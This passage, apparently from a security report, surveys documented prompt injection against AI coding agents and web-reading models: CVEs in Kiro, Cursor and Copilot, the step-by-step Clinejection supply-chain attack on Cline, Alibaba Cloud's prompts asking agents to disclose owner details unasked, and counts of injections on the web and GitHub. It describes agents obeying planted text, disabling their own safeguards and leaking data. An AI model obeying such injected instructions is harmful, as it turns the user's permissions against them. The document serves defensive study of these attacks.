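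Human confirmation did not stop an attack on Kiro. Fishbein (2026), in *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*, describes work with Eran Segal in which hidden text on a web page made Kiro rewrite the file listing its outside tools and then start a program of the attacker's choice. The developer had to approve fetching the page but not changing the file. A warning sometimes appeared afterwards, but Kiro loaded the changed file whatever the developer answered.

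The attack succeeded within one or two attempts. However, the developer in the published test had asked Kiro to fetch the page and follow its instructions, which makes Kiro more likely to obey them than a request for a summary would. Fishbein suggests that a summary request would also be enough, but the published example does not show this.

Fishbein and Segal reported the flaw on 11 February 2026. AWS told them on 3 April that it had released a fix, and they confirmed that version 0.11.130 was safe. Gridinsoft's *AWS Kiro Flaw Turned Hidden Web Text Into Code Execution* notes that their research does not show that attackers have exploited the flaw.

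According to Fishbein, Amazon decided not to issue a CVE for this flaw. But on 2 June AWS had published a CVE for a flaw that looks very much like it. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) covers Kiro before version 0.11 and describes "crafted instructions" that make Kiro's file-writing tool change sensitive files, so that the attacker's commands run. AWS credits another security company, Cymulate. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) gives the CVE a CVSS score of 8.8 and names the file from Fishbein's attack as one of its targets. The two teams may well have found the same weakness, in which case the CVE also covers Fishbein's flaw.

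The same article reports a separate data-theft flaw, found by the company Mindgard, that has no CVE. The victim had to open a malicious project in a particular way and then send the agent any message. Amazon fixed the flaw on 15 January 2026, more than seven months before the article appeared.

Other companies' products had related problems throughout the year. *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) reported attacks on Cursor's command-line tool, OpenAI's Codex app and Gemini CLI as well as Kiro. In July, *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) described how hidden text in Microsoft's service for managing software projects could make a coding agent use a developer's permissions against them. The same month, the security company Wiz published GhostApproval, a way around the approval step in six major coding assistants. *GhostApproval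 Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) attributes it to how the assistants handle symbolic links. These are files that point to other files, and programmers knew they could be dangerous long before AI assistants existed.

The most recent group of flaws is in the web browsers built into coding tools. In November 2026, Smith reported in *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* that malicious pages could steal credentials and read local files through products including Cursor, Codex and Claude Desktop. Pages could also get agents to disable their own safeguards, the same weakness that Rehberger had reported in Copilot more than a year earlier.

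### Whether these are prompt injection vulnerabilities

Most of these attacks combine prompt injection with an ordinary software flaw, such as a missing permission check. It is debatable whether a CVE number identifies the injection or the software flaw, though the official records mostly identify the flaw.

| CVE | Product | Weakness named in the record | Injected instructions in the official description |
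|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53773 | GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio | Command injection (CWE-77) | Not mentioned |
| CVE-2025-54135 | Cursor | Operating system command injection (CWE-78) and use of functions from an untrusted source (CWE-829) | Mentioned as one part of the attack |
| CVE-2025-64660 | GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code | Improper access control | Not mentioned |
| CVE-2026-10591 | Kiro | Incorrect permissions (CWE-732) | Mentioned only as "crafted instructions" |

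Fishbein defends this way of classifying them. No one knows how to stop a model from ever obeying planted text, so a secure product has to remain safe when the model does obey. On this view, Kiro was at fault for letting its agent change a file that controlled which programs would run. Cursor's advisory, as quoted by SecurityWeek, likewise describes the file flaw as exploitable "if chained with a separate prompt injection vulnerability". The repairs also fit this classification, since Cursor and AWS changed what their agents could do to certain files. Installing the update protected a developer from that attack, even though the model was as easy to fool as before.

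Others regard the injection itself as the vulnerability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 papers in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and traced the vulnerability to the lack of privilege separation between trusted requests and untrusted text. Abu similarly argues from experience that the same kind of flaw keeps reappearing in different products because the model's output decides what an agent does next. Counting only the missing permission checks would make these flaws look like unrelated mistakes.

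The cases can be sorted by whether the attack would still work if the model ignored all planted instructions. Some attacks on AI editors would. CVE-2025-54136, another flaw in Cursor, let somebody with permission to change a project make a tool configuration malicious after the user had approved it. In Kiro, opening a malicious project was enough to run an attacker's code, according to AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026). Neither attack required deceiving a model, so neither belongs in a history of prompt injection.

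CurXecute needs both the injection, which is the attacker's only way to make Cursor write the file, and the file flaw, which lets the agent write it without asking first. Both answers are defensible, and the better one depends on the purpose. A company deciding what to repair needs to know about the missing check. For a history of how attackers use language models, the method of entry matters more, so CurXecute should count as prompt injection regardless of how its record classifies it.

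None of the weaknesses named in the table is CWE-1427, so counts under that category leave out some of the most serious cases. If attackers ever exploited the Copilot flaw, its record would be especially easy to misread, because the description mentions only command injection, an attack much older than language models.

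## Documented malicious use against deployed agents

The flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products, Cursor and Kiro have no known victims. The clearest case of malicious prompt injection against a working agent is the attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, in January and February 2026. People downloaded the resulting unauthorised version of Cline about 4,000 times. Marzouk found flaws in Cline itself, but the attacker did not get in through Cline. They very probably used a separate agent that Cline's developers had set up to sort bug reports.

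### From a bug report to an unauthorised release

Programmers use Cline either as a code editor extension, which had passed 5 million installs, or as a command-line program from npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent to the project's GitHub repository to read and respond to new bug reports. It ran Anthropic's Claude Code on GitHub's build servers. The maintainers let any GitHub user trigger the agent and allowed it to run commands. Aikido's PromptPwnd research had publicly described this combination.

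The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explained how a single bug report could lead to control of Cline's releases:

1. The attacker puts instructions in the title of a bug report, which the system copies into the agent's prompt.
2. The agent follows them and installs a package that runs the attacker's code on the build server.
3. That code has no access to the passwords for publishing Cline, but it can alter saved files that the nightly release job also uses.
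4. The nightly job loads the altered files, and the attacker's code copies the publishing tokens.
5. The attacker uses a token to publish a version of Cline.

Only the first two steps depend on deceiving a model. The rest are attacks on build systems that security researchers already knew about, and Khan had published a tool that automates much of the third step. Khan tested the injection on a copy of the repository, using Claude Opus 4.5. The model followed the injected instructions in every attempt, though the article does not give the number.

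Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, eleven days after the agent appeared. Khan sent three more messages, the last on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent and started replacing its credentials within 30 minutes.

By then Khan had also noticed in Cline's public build records that the nightly release job had failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February, leaving a trace typical of Khan's own tool. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced every publishing credential and that users did not need to take any action.

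Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the developers deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February and left the exposed one active. They checked their work on an npm management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not display the exposed one.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, 2.3.0, which also installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that users had not asked for. The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later. It was suspicious because a user account had published the release, whereas earlier ones had come from an automated process (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). Version 2.3.0 remained the current one for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. Cline marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30 and revoked the right token.

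### Whether the sorting agent was the way in

Khan did not treat the injection as an established fact, though many summaries do. Khan's article of 9 February called the sorting agent "the most obvious path" for whoever had interfered with the nightly builds, but said the actual starting point was unclear. Cline's post-mortem explains, under the heading "How did it happen?", what an attacker "could" do through the agent, without stating that anyone did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses the word "reportedly".

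Stronger evidence came on 19 February in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted bug report, filed on 28 January, with an injection in its title. The account that filed it had a name almost identical to that of GitHub's build service. After about five minutes, the account closed the report and changed the title to "user error". It then opened and closed a series of test reports until 31 January, the day the strange build failures began.

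The wording closely followed Khan's tests. Khan had run them on a public copy of Cline's repository, so others could see the method even though the report to Cline was private. Khan has denied owning the account and says none of the testing took place on Cline's real repository.

The archived report proves that someone attempted a prompt injection against a live agent without permission, 38 days after Cline deployed it and 12 days before Khan's article. The evidence for the later steps is less direct.

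| Step | Public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Injected bug report | Archived copy from 28 January | The attacker's identity |
| Agent runs the attacker's code | Claude did so in all of Khan's tests on a copy | A log from Cline's own build server |
| Altered files reach the nightly job | Unusual failures from 31 January to 3 February | The files themselves |
| Theft of the tokens | Anonymous email of 10 February | A record of the tokens leaving |
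| Unauthorised release | The package, and Cline's confirmation that the exposed token published it | Proof that the same person did all of this |

The anonymous email has some value as evidence because its sender correctly said that the npm token still worked when Cline believed it had replaced it. Somebody who had never held the token would have needed a lucky guess to get that right. The sender said the same of the OpenVSX token, which fits less well because Cline says it had properly replaced that one on 9 February, but the sender may have last tried it before then.

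The sorting agent was probably the entry point, although someone could in principle have obtained the npm token another way. The injection, the build failures, the email and the release happened in the order expected from Khan's account, and neither Khan nor Cline suggests a different explanation.

Bargury goes further and attributes the whole attack to one account with "high confidence". The investigation relied on an AI tool built on Claude Code, and the write-up has some mistakes. It dates the theft of the credentials to the minute the injected report appeared, although the tokens could leave only when the nightly job ran. It also says both that the attacker's script was lost and that it was recovered. Bargury infers the link between the account and the February release from the order of events, since nothing in the package identifies the account. These problems do not affect the archived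 bug report, which anyone with access to the archive can check.

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes an unknown actor exploiting the flaw on 17 February, eight days after Khan's disclosure, but Cline had removed the agent within half an hour of that disclosure. The attacker must have taken the token before the removal and used it later. Khan's article therefore did not cause the theft, though Khan's public test copy may have given the attacker the idea.

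The motive is also uncertain. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter hoping for a reward. The same account had just used an ordinary command injection to attack a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. The contents of the Cline release support this view, since an attacker with criminal aims could have added something much worse.

However, Cline had not invited such attempts, as New Relic had. A bug hunter would normally stop after proving that the token worked, but this person installed unrequested software on strangers' computers. On the six-stage scale, the incident is certainly an attempt in the wild. It is probably also a success, because the injection very likely gave an outsider the ability to publish Cline, and somebody did so. Whether it was malicious depends on whether the word requires intending harm.

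### What reached Cline's users

StepSecurity's figure of 4,000 downloads is a count of requests for the package, not of computers. A build server may fetch the same package many times a day, and security companies download new releases to inspect them.

The number is also close to Cline's usual downloads for a period that long. A report by the security company Socket, collected by the AI Incident Database, puts Cline's usual npm downloads at around 90,000 a week, or nearly 4,300 every eight hours. So the downloads seem to have come from people and machines installing Cline as usual, not from new users drawn in by the attacker.

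Some of those installations took effect. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* quotes Microsoft's security researchers as seeing a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Microsoft gave no figure in the quoted passage, so the number of affected computers is unknown.

OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source program, and the rest of the Cline package was identical to the previous release. Likhith still considers secretly installing OpenClaw dangerous, because it can run commands, read the whole disk, and keep running after the user removes Cline. Likhith also points to a serious flaw in older versions that let an attacker take control of the agent. The flaw is less relevant here because the altered package fetched the latest version of OpenClaw, and its developers had already fixed the flaw.

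Snyk quotes the researcher Yuval Zacharia as saying that an attacker who can send prompts to such an agent would not need to write malware. This is a good reason to worry about the technique, but nobody has reported that the attacker sent OpenClaw any prompts after it was installed. Cline says nobody accessed or stole user data.

The official labels for the release differ widely. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the security advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the severity "LOW" and calls OpenClaw non-malicious. The same database has a second entry for the release, OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), titled "Malicious code in cline". Bargury objected strongly to the low rating. The disagreement is mostly about whether to measure the damage the release did, which was small, or the ability the attacker had gained to send any code to Cline's users.

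The attacker could have done far more damage through the editor extension. The marketplaces tie publishing tokens to the publisher rather than to a single product, so the tokens in the nightly job could also have released an update to the main extension, which many users would have received automatically. This was possible until Cline replaced those tokens on 9 February, perhaps more than a week after the theft. Cline checked every version published since December and found none that was unauthorised. Willison (2026) noted with relief in *Clinejection* that the attacker went no further than OpenClaw.

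### Amazon Q and Nx: prompts planted after a break-in

In two incidents from the summer of 2025, attackers used hostile prompts after getting in by other means, though both incidents often appear in lists of real prompt injection attacks.

In July, an attacker used a GitHub token with too many permissions to add a prompt to the source code of Amazon Q Developer's extension for Visual Studio Code. Amazon then released the extension with the prompt, which directed an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said an error in the attacker's code had prevented it from running.

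In August, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, on npm. When a developer installed one, a script looked for AI coding tools on the computer. Snyk reports that the script started Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q with their approval checks switched off and used them to find and steal data.

Read literally, the usual definition of prompt injection covers these cases, which is presumably why people count them. But the Nx attack differs from an indirect injection, in which the attacker gains access through the text itself. The malicious program was already running on the developer's computer with the developer's privileges, and it prompted the AI tool the same way the developer would have.

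A model that could perfectly distinguish its user's requests from everything else it reads would have ignored the title of the bug report, and the attack on Cline would have failed at the second step. It would not have stopped the Nx attack, because that prompt arrived as the user's own request. Removing the AI tools would not have made the Nx developers safe either, because a program that can start Claude Code can also search the disk itself. The attackers may have preferred an AI tool because it could judge which files were worth taking.

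Snyk presents the Cline incident as a step beyond Nx because the agent ran on a build server rather than a developer's machine. The more important change is that the Cline attackers probably got in through the agent, whereas the Nx attackers used an agent after they had already gained access.

The 2025 cases show that, by that summer, some attackers expected to find agents with broad permissions on developers' computers and had written code to exploit them. These cases belong in a history of how criminals use AI tools, but counting them as successful prompt injections would overstate how well documented such injections are.

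### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to its users' agents

In early December 2026, the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba Cloud admitted to sending unrequested instructions to other people's agents. Its customers can manage their servers and databases with a command-line tool. A developer who let an AI agent use the tool found that, after about an hour of normal work, some requests returned errors containing a long English text addressed to the agent.

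The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists the information requested by the injected text, none of which was needed for the developer's requests to the cloud service. The text asked for the computer's login name and internet address, the email address the developer used for code, the location of the code repository, and the agent's name, model, task, instructions, limits and tools.

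The developer, who posts as ZengLeiPro on the forum V2EX, tried to rule out a tampered tool or an intruder on the network. The responses came over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. A separate program received them too, but only when it identified itself exactly as the official tool did. This was one person's test, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. Alibaba Cloud then confirmed it, which removed most of the doubt.

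In a statement on 2 December, Alibaba Cloud called the text a security countermeasure. It said a user's agent had made requests at a high rate and triggered a rule against automated abuse. The rule blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the agent's environment, so that the company could tell suspicious traffic from normal use. The company said it would use any answers only for security. It promised to reserve such countermeasures for cases with conclusive evidence of malicious use and to stop sending them as prompts.

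That explanation is plausible, though perhaps incomplete. Cloud providers do have to deal with automated abuse, and defenders have started to use injection themselves. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) describes deceptive prompts that send an intruder's agent after decoys. In tests, these prompts reduced the success of attacks by up to 91%.

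A decoy works on an agent that has broken in, whereas Alibaba Cloud's prompt reached the agent of a user making ordinary requests. An agent's name might help a provider recognise automated traffic, but it is harder to see why the provider would need a code repository's address or the agent's instructions. The company could also have asked the customer. Instead, it relied on the agent to answer without asking its owner.

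Alibaba Cloud blamed a high rate of requests, but The Hacker News points out that this does not explain why a single request was enough to bring the prompt back in the developer's later tests. The earlier hour of heavy use may have had a lasting effect on the developer's account or setup.

There is no evidence that any agent sent the data. The developer supplied none of it, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any from others. The case is therefore an attempt in the wild. Its sender is known, which is rare, and its stated purpose is not criminal. It also weakens the common advice to let agents read only trusted sources, because many developers would have trusted their own cloud provider.

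### Other reports from 2026

Criminals have also targeted AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found public websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This attempt had an obvious financial motive, which the Cline incident lacked. The report does not establish that any agent made a payment.

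A month later, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against agents. This is some evidence that criminals see opportunities in such attacks, although tools still in development have no victims yet.

A successful payment of this kind might never become public. The agent's owner would see a transfer made by their own software with their own credentials, and might blame a model error. Unusually, much of the evidence in the Cline case was public, including the bug reports, build records and npm's list of releases. An independent archive had also saved the report that the attacker deleted.

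### Prompt injection and the KEV catalogue

As of early December 2026, no prompt injection flaw is known to be in KEV, CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. The catalogue had 1,401 entries in August 2025, according to CISA.

The catalogue includes flaws in AI software. The entries below all describe conventional weaknesses, although news reports about such flaws can give the impression that the catalogue now includes prompt injection.

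| Product | Purpose | Flaw | When CISA reported exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Building AI agents from ready-made blocks | Code injection | March 2026 |
| Ray | Spreading machine-learning work over many computers | Attack through a developer's web browser | August 2026 |
| LiteLLM | Connecting applications to many language models | Faulty check of login credentials | September 2026 |
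| Kestra | Automating workflows | Command injection | September 2026 |
| MONAI Label | Labelling medical images | Access to files outside the permitted folder | November 2026 |

None of these attacks requires a model to follow planted instructions. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) explains that an attacker could get into LiteLLM with a made-up login token and perhaps reach the tools connected to it. A prompt injection might target the same tools, but this attacker would reach them directly.

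The Ray flaw looks more like indirect injection, because the victim only has to visit a malicious web page. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) describes how such a page could make the developer's browser send commands to Ray. However, no language model reads the page.

The MONAI Label case is also confusing, because here the AI agents were the attackers. They used a flaw in MONAI Label to gain full control of machines, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026). The flaw was an ordinary error in handling file paths, which 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log* lists as "path traversal".

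Attackers are clearly interested in AI systems. In August 2026, Microsoft documented break-ins through LiteLLM, Kestra and a third product in which intruders stole credentials and used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. While so many of these systems have ordinary security flaws, attackers have less reason to rely on prompt injection, which can work on one attempt and fail on the next.

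A broader count gives a similar picture. The security company Expel reviewed more than 1,250 CVEs in AI products in August 2026 and found evidence of exploitation for 4.2%, or roughly 50. Expel counted published demonstrations as evidence, along with high scores on EPSS, which estimates the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, so the share that attackers have used is probably lower. One of the flaws Expel highlights is CVE-2023-29374, the arithmetic flaw in LangChain, which does depend on prompt injection. Its EPSS score of about 40% is a forecast and doesn't show that anyone has exploited the flaw.

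The absence of prompt injection entries in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because a search for "prompt injection" would miss any flaw recorded as command injection, as GitHub Copilot's was.

Deployed agents have also had vulnerabilities with no documented malicious use. In November 2026, vuln.today described a flaw in OpenHuman, an assistant that connects to a user's email and chat accounts. A message from a stranger could make its background agents forward mail or post messages without the user doing anything or being asked for approval. The agents checked for new material every 20 minutes by default. There was no known exploitation, and the attack depended on the model following the instructions in the message.

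The catalogue requires a CVE number, which also seems to exclude the Cline case. OSV's copy of the advisory covers the unauthorised release but not the sorting agent. It lists no weakness type and no publication date in the US National Vulnerability Database, which suggests that the incident never received a CVE. nnU-Net, a medical imaging project whose sorting agent had a very similar flaw, received CVE-2026-44246 in May 2026, although nobody is known to have attacked it.

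## How common injections are on the web and on GitHub

A single incident such as the attack on Cline can't show how often people attempt prompt injection. In 2026, five research teams searched for planted instructions, four on the web and one on GitHub. Most of the instructions they found came from people who didn't appear to want to steal anything, such as website owners trying to keep bots away and programmers leaving notes for their own agents.

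### 15,387 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports the largest published count. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches.

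They accepted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information a server sends before the page, because such wording has no ordinary use there. They reviewed the other matches partly by hand and partly in groups, which left 12,075 injections. They also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, and found 3,312 more, for a total of 15,387.

Two different rates are possible:

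- All three sources: 15,387 ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ 13 per million addresses
- Common Crawl alone: 12,075 ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ 10 per million addresses

Nakibly and Babo (2026) quote the higher rate in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, but the lower one is sounder. The higher rate includes results from Censys and Shodan, which they searched only for servers that matched injection phrases. Those results add injections to the numerator without adding the many clean addresses to the denominator.

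At a rate of 10 injections per million addresses, an agent that read 100,000 random addresses from the archive would encounter about one. But agents don't read at random. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and much more common beyond the top 100,000, although rates were also higher on job listings and shopping sites, including some popular ones.

The total also overstates how many people have thought of writing an injection. The researchers sorted the injections into 363 templates, each covering small variations on the same wording, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of the total. The most common template, an instruction to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another appeared on 1,463 pages on only two hosts.

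### Who writes them and why

Website operators wrote 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that others supply to a platform, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in user comments and similar posts. Greshake and colleagues had worried about strangers planting text on sites that other people trust, but such injections make up a small part of this sample.

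The researchers inferred each injection's aim from its wording. Some had more than one, so the figures add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or make its output useless | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Replace the model's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
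| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The paper classifies disruption as offensive, but the usual target is a program that copies web pages in bulk, and a site owner who feeds it nonsense may well see this as self-defence. A much smaller group of 157 injections tried to make the model run commands, including some that would delete files or databases. The 13 attempts to steal data were on ten hosts.

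People have a clearer motive to inject prompts when they know a model will judge them. The sample included 502 demands for positive reviews and 48 attempts to promote a job candidate. Nakibly and Babo cite a study by Zhang and colleagues that found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés, roughly a thousand times the rate for web addresses.

The researchers looked up older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection then. This can't show whether the practice was growing, because the search covered only pages that had an injection in October 2025 and left out any whose owners had removed one before that date.

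### How often models obeyed the web injections

The researchers drew 100 different injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. The models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

The paper's headline figure of up to 8% is for small models that received the page as plain text, the combination with the highest rate. The other groups of models followed the injection in 2.4% to 3.4% of their plain-text trials. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that shows a passage was invisible, so the injection looks like any other sentence.

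Across all 13 models, compliance fell from 3.9% with plain text to 1.1% when the models received the page's HTML code. Some of that drop occurred because models failed to answer, so they neither obeyed the injection nor summarised the page. The code was often too long for a model to process, and a fifth of the HTML trials ended in an error, compared with fewer than 1% of the plain-text trials.

In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that points out an injection will ignore it.

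These results don't measure harm by agents. The models had no tools, so the worst they could do was write a bad summary, and an agent with other tasks might be easier or harder to mislead. A low success rate is still a concern when an injection stays online for a year and many systems read it.

### Google's and Unit 42's different conclusions

In April 2026, Google described a similar search of several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. Software selected pages containing well-known injection phrases, Google's Gemini model checked whether the text was out of place, and people reviewed the results. Google found pranks, harmless guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away from sites. One site had text meant to lure agents to a page that would never finish loading.

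The few injections that aimed to steal data or delete files were crude. Google's example of attempted theft was a website author's experiment, and Google thought the deletion command it cited was unlikely to work. It concluded that attackers had not yet "productionized this research at scale", meaning they were not routinely using the advanced attacks that researchers had published.

Google also found 32% more injections in its malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published no counts, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. If the numbers were small, a few people copying the same prank could account for the increase.

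The finding of low sophistication also depends on the method, because a search for popular phrases will mostly find injections that use them. Google acknowledged that its search might miss less common phrases.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sounds more alarmed. It calls indirect injection on the web "no longer merely theoretical" and says attackers are actively using it. From data the company collects about websites, the team identified 22 techniques for hiding an injection or getting it past a model's safeguards.

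Its best example is a scam advertisement that it first reported in December 2025. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text told any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. The team found 24 injection attempts on one such page, and labels in the code named the methods used.

The scam page's author had an obvious financial motive and put some effort into the attempt, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working advertisement checker. The page therefore counts as an attempt in the wild, the fifth of the six stages, with no evidence of the sixth.

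Unit 42's other figures are harder to use. It rates severity by the attacker's apparent aim, so a hidden comment telling an AI system to delete its database is rated "critical" even if no system that reads the page could do it. The most common aim was irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2% and getting past content moderation at 9.5%. Without a total, these percentages can't be converted into numbers of attacks.

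The samples also differ a good deal. Visible text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%, while *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* classed 87% of its injections as invisible to human visitors. Neither set of percentages can be assumed to describe the whole web.

Google's conclusion is compatible with Unit 42's if "no longer merely theoretical" means only that someone with bad intentions has tried prompt injection, which a single scammer is enough to establish. Google's claim was about scale and skill, and a few striking pages don't refute it. Unit 42's talk of weapons goes further than its evidence, because it doesn't identify anyone these pages harmed.

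### Whose payment-fraud examples they are

The examples of payment fraud come from the security company Forcepoint, and Google's post contains none. Accounts that credit Google with them have probably confused the two companies, which published their findings in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers both reports and attributes the payment cases to Forcepoint.

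Sewani's Forcepoint report, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes a page that instructed agents to send $5,000 through PayPal and another that directed them to a donation link. The PayPal site was already on Unit 42's list in March, so adding the two companies' cases together would count it twice.

Sewani's ten "verified" cases are ones where he confirmed that the text was on the page. There is no evidence that an agent sent any money. Some of the cases also look less sinister than their labels. One supposed denial-of-service attack is a hidden copyright notice that tells AI systems to write a poem about corn instead of answering questions about the page. Another asks for an API key but also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", a term for the hidden answer in hacking contests, so it may be part of a puzzle.

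Later descriptions of the findings were stronger than the report's own. Forcepoint's web page *Prompt Injection Attacks* calls the ten cases "working attacks". Freestone (2026) wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* that Google and Forcepoint had reported attacks "being executed against production AI systems". The two companies had found instructions on web pages but had not shown a production system carrying them out.

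Sewani also took repeated wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools. The larger web study found even more repetition but no evidence of coordination. Wording can repeat because people copy injections they have seen elsewhere.

### 43 attacks in 142.7 million GitHub items

Nakibly and Babo of the security company Radware studied GitHub, where agents read strangers' text and often hold access tokens. They collected every public issue (a bug report or request) and every proposed code change created from June to September 2026. They added comments and older items from a partial archive, which brought the total to 142.7 million.

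The researchers searched for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to agents. Nearly 5 million items contained some, most of it harmless. Two language models narrowed these down to 13,141. More than half of those consisted entirely of text that GitHub had copied from the projects' own forms. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281.

The models labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks. On review, the researchers confirmed only 32 of these and found another 11 among items the models had labelled differently. Counting attacks by the models' labels alone would therefore have overstated their number more than twentyfold.

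Two thirds of the 2,281 findings came from projects coordinating their own agents, for instance through a hidden note in which one agent claims a task so that others leave it alone. Another 374 steered what an agent wrote, for instance by setting the language of a code review. Another 345 restricted other people's agents, set traps for them or asked them to identify themselves. Only 43 were attacks, which the researchers define as attempts to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests.

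| What the researchers counted | Calculation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Web injections of any kind, Common Crawl only | 12,075 in 1.2 billion | 1 in 99,000 |
| GitHub text aimed at AI systems | 2,281 in 142.7 million | 1 in 63,000 |
| Attacks on GitHub | 43 in 142.7 million | 1 in 3.3 million |
| Attempted data theft on the web, all three sources | 13 in 1.2 billion | 1 in 92 million |
| Attempted theft of secrets on GitHub | 19 in 142.7 million | 1 in 7.5 million |

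On these figures, attempts to steal were about twelve times as frequent on GitHub as on the web. The search methods were too different for the exact ratio to mean much, but a higher rate on GitHub makes sense, because a GitHub agent is far more likely than a page summariser to have access to something worth stealing.

Besides the 19 attempts to steal secrets, there were 16 attempts to use an agent for the attacker's benefit and eight to forge its verdict on a report or proposed change. In one case, a user of a small game bot requested a new command. In hidden text, the user asked the coding agent to make the command give them a million points whenever anyone ran it, and to keep this secret during review.

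One account posted 11 of the 43 attacks in its own repositories on a single day. They told any agent working there to follow the account and endorse its projects. Counting these 11 as one attack leaves 33, or one in 4.3 million items.

Many of the other authors had chosen their targets carefully, preparation that the copied templates common on the web did not require. Nineteen attacks targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the target agent's own tools or output fields, which the author could have learned only from the project's configuration files.

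It is unclear how many of the attackers were criminals. Their accounts had a median age of 2.8 years, so most had not been created for the attacks. Six attacks would have sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack has run. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks because the services could receive real secrets, but they excluded 11 harmless tests that were openly labeled as tests. It is also unclear whether the attack on Cline came from a thief or a bug hunter.

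The combined rate of all hidden text for AI systems more than doubled, from 7.0 per million new issues and proposed changes in June to 15.4 in September. Projects' notes to their own agents drove this growth. The monthly counts of attacks over the same period were 15, 5, 8 and 4, and 11 of the 15 in June came from a single account. These counts show no sign of the increase that Google saw on the web, though they are small enough that an increase could easily go unnoticed.

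On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Maintainers had closed some of the reports, but closing a report on GitHub doesn't remove its text, so an agent could still read it.

### Replaying the GitHub attacks

Nakibly and Babo also tried all 43 attacks on five current models, each playing the kind of agent that the attack targeted. The tools were imitations that only recorded the actions the models requested. The researchers repeated each test without the hidden text, and counted an action as obedience only if the model did not also request it in the repeat.

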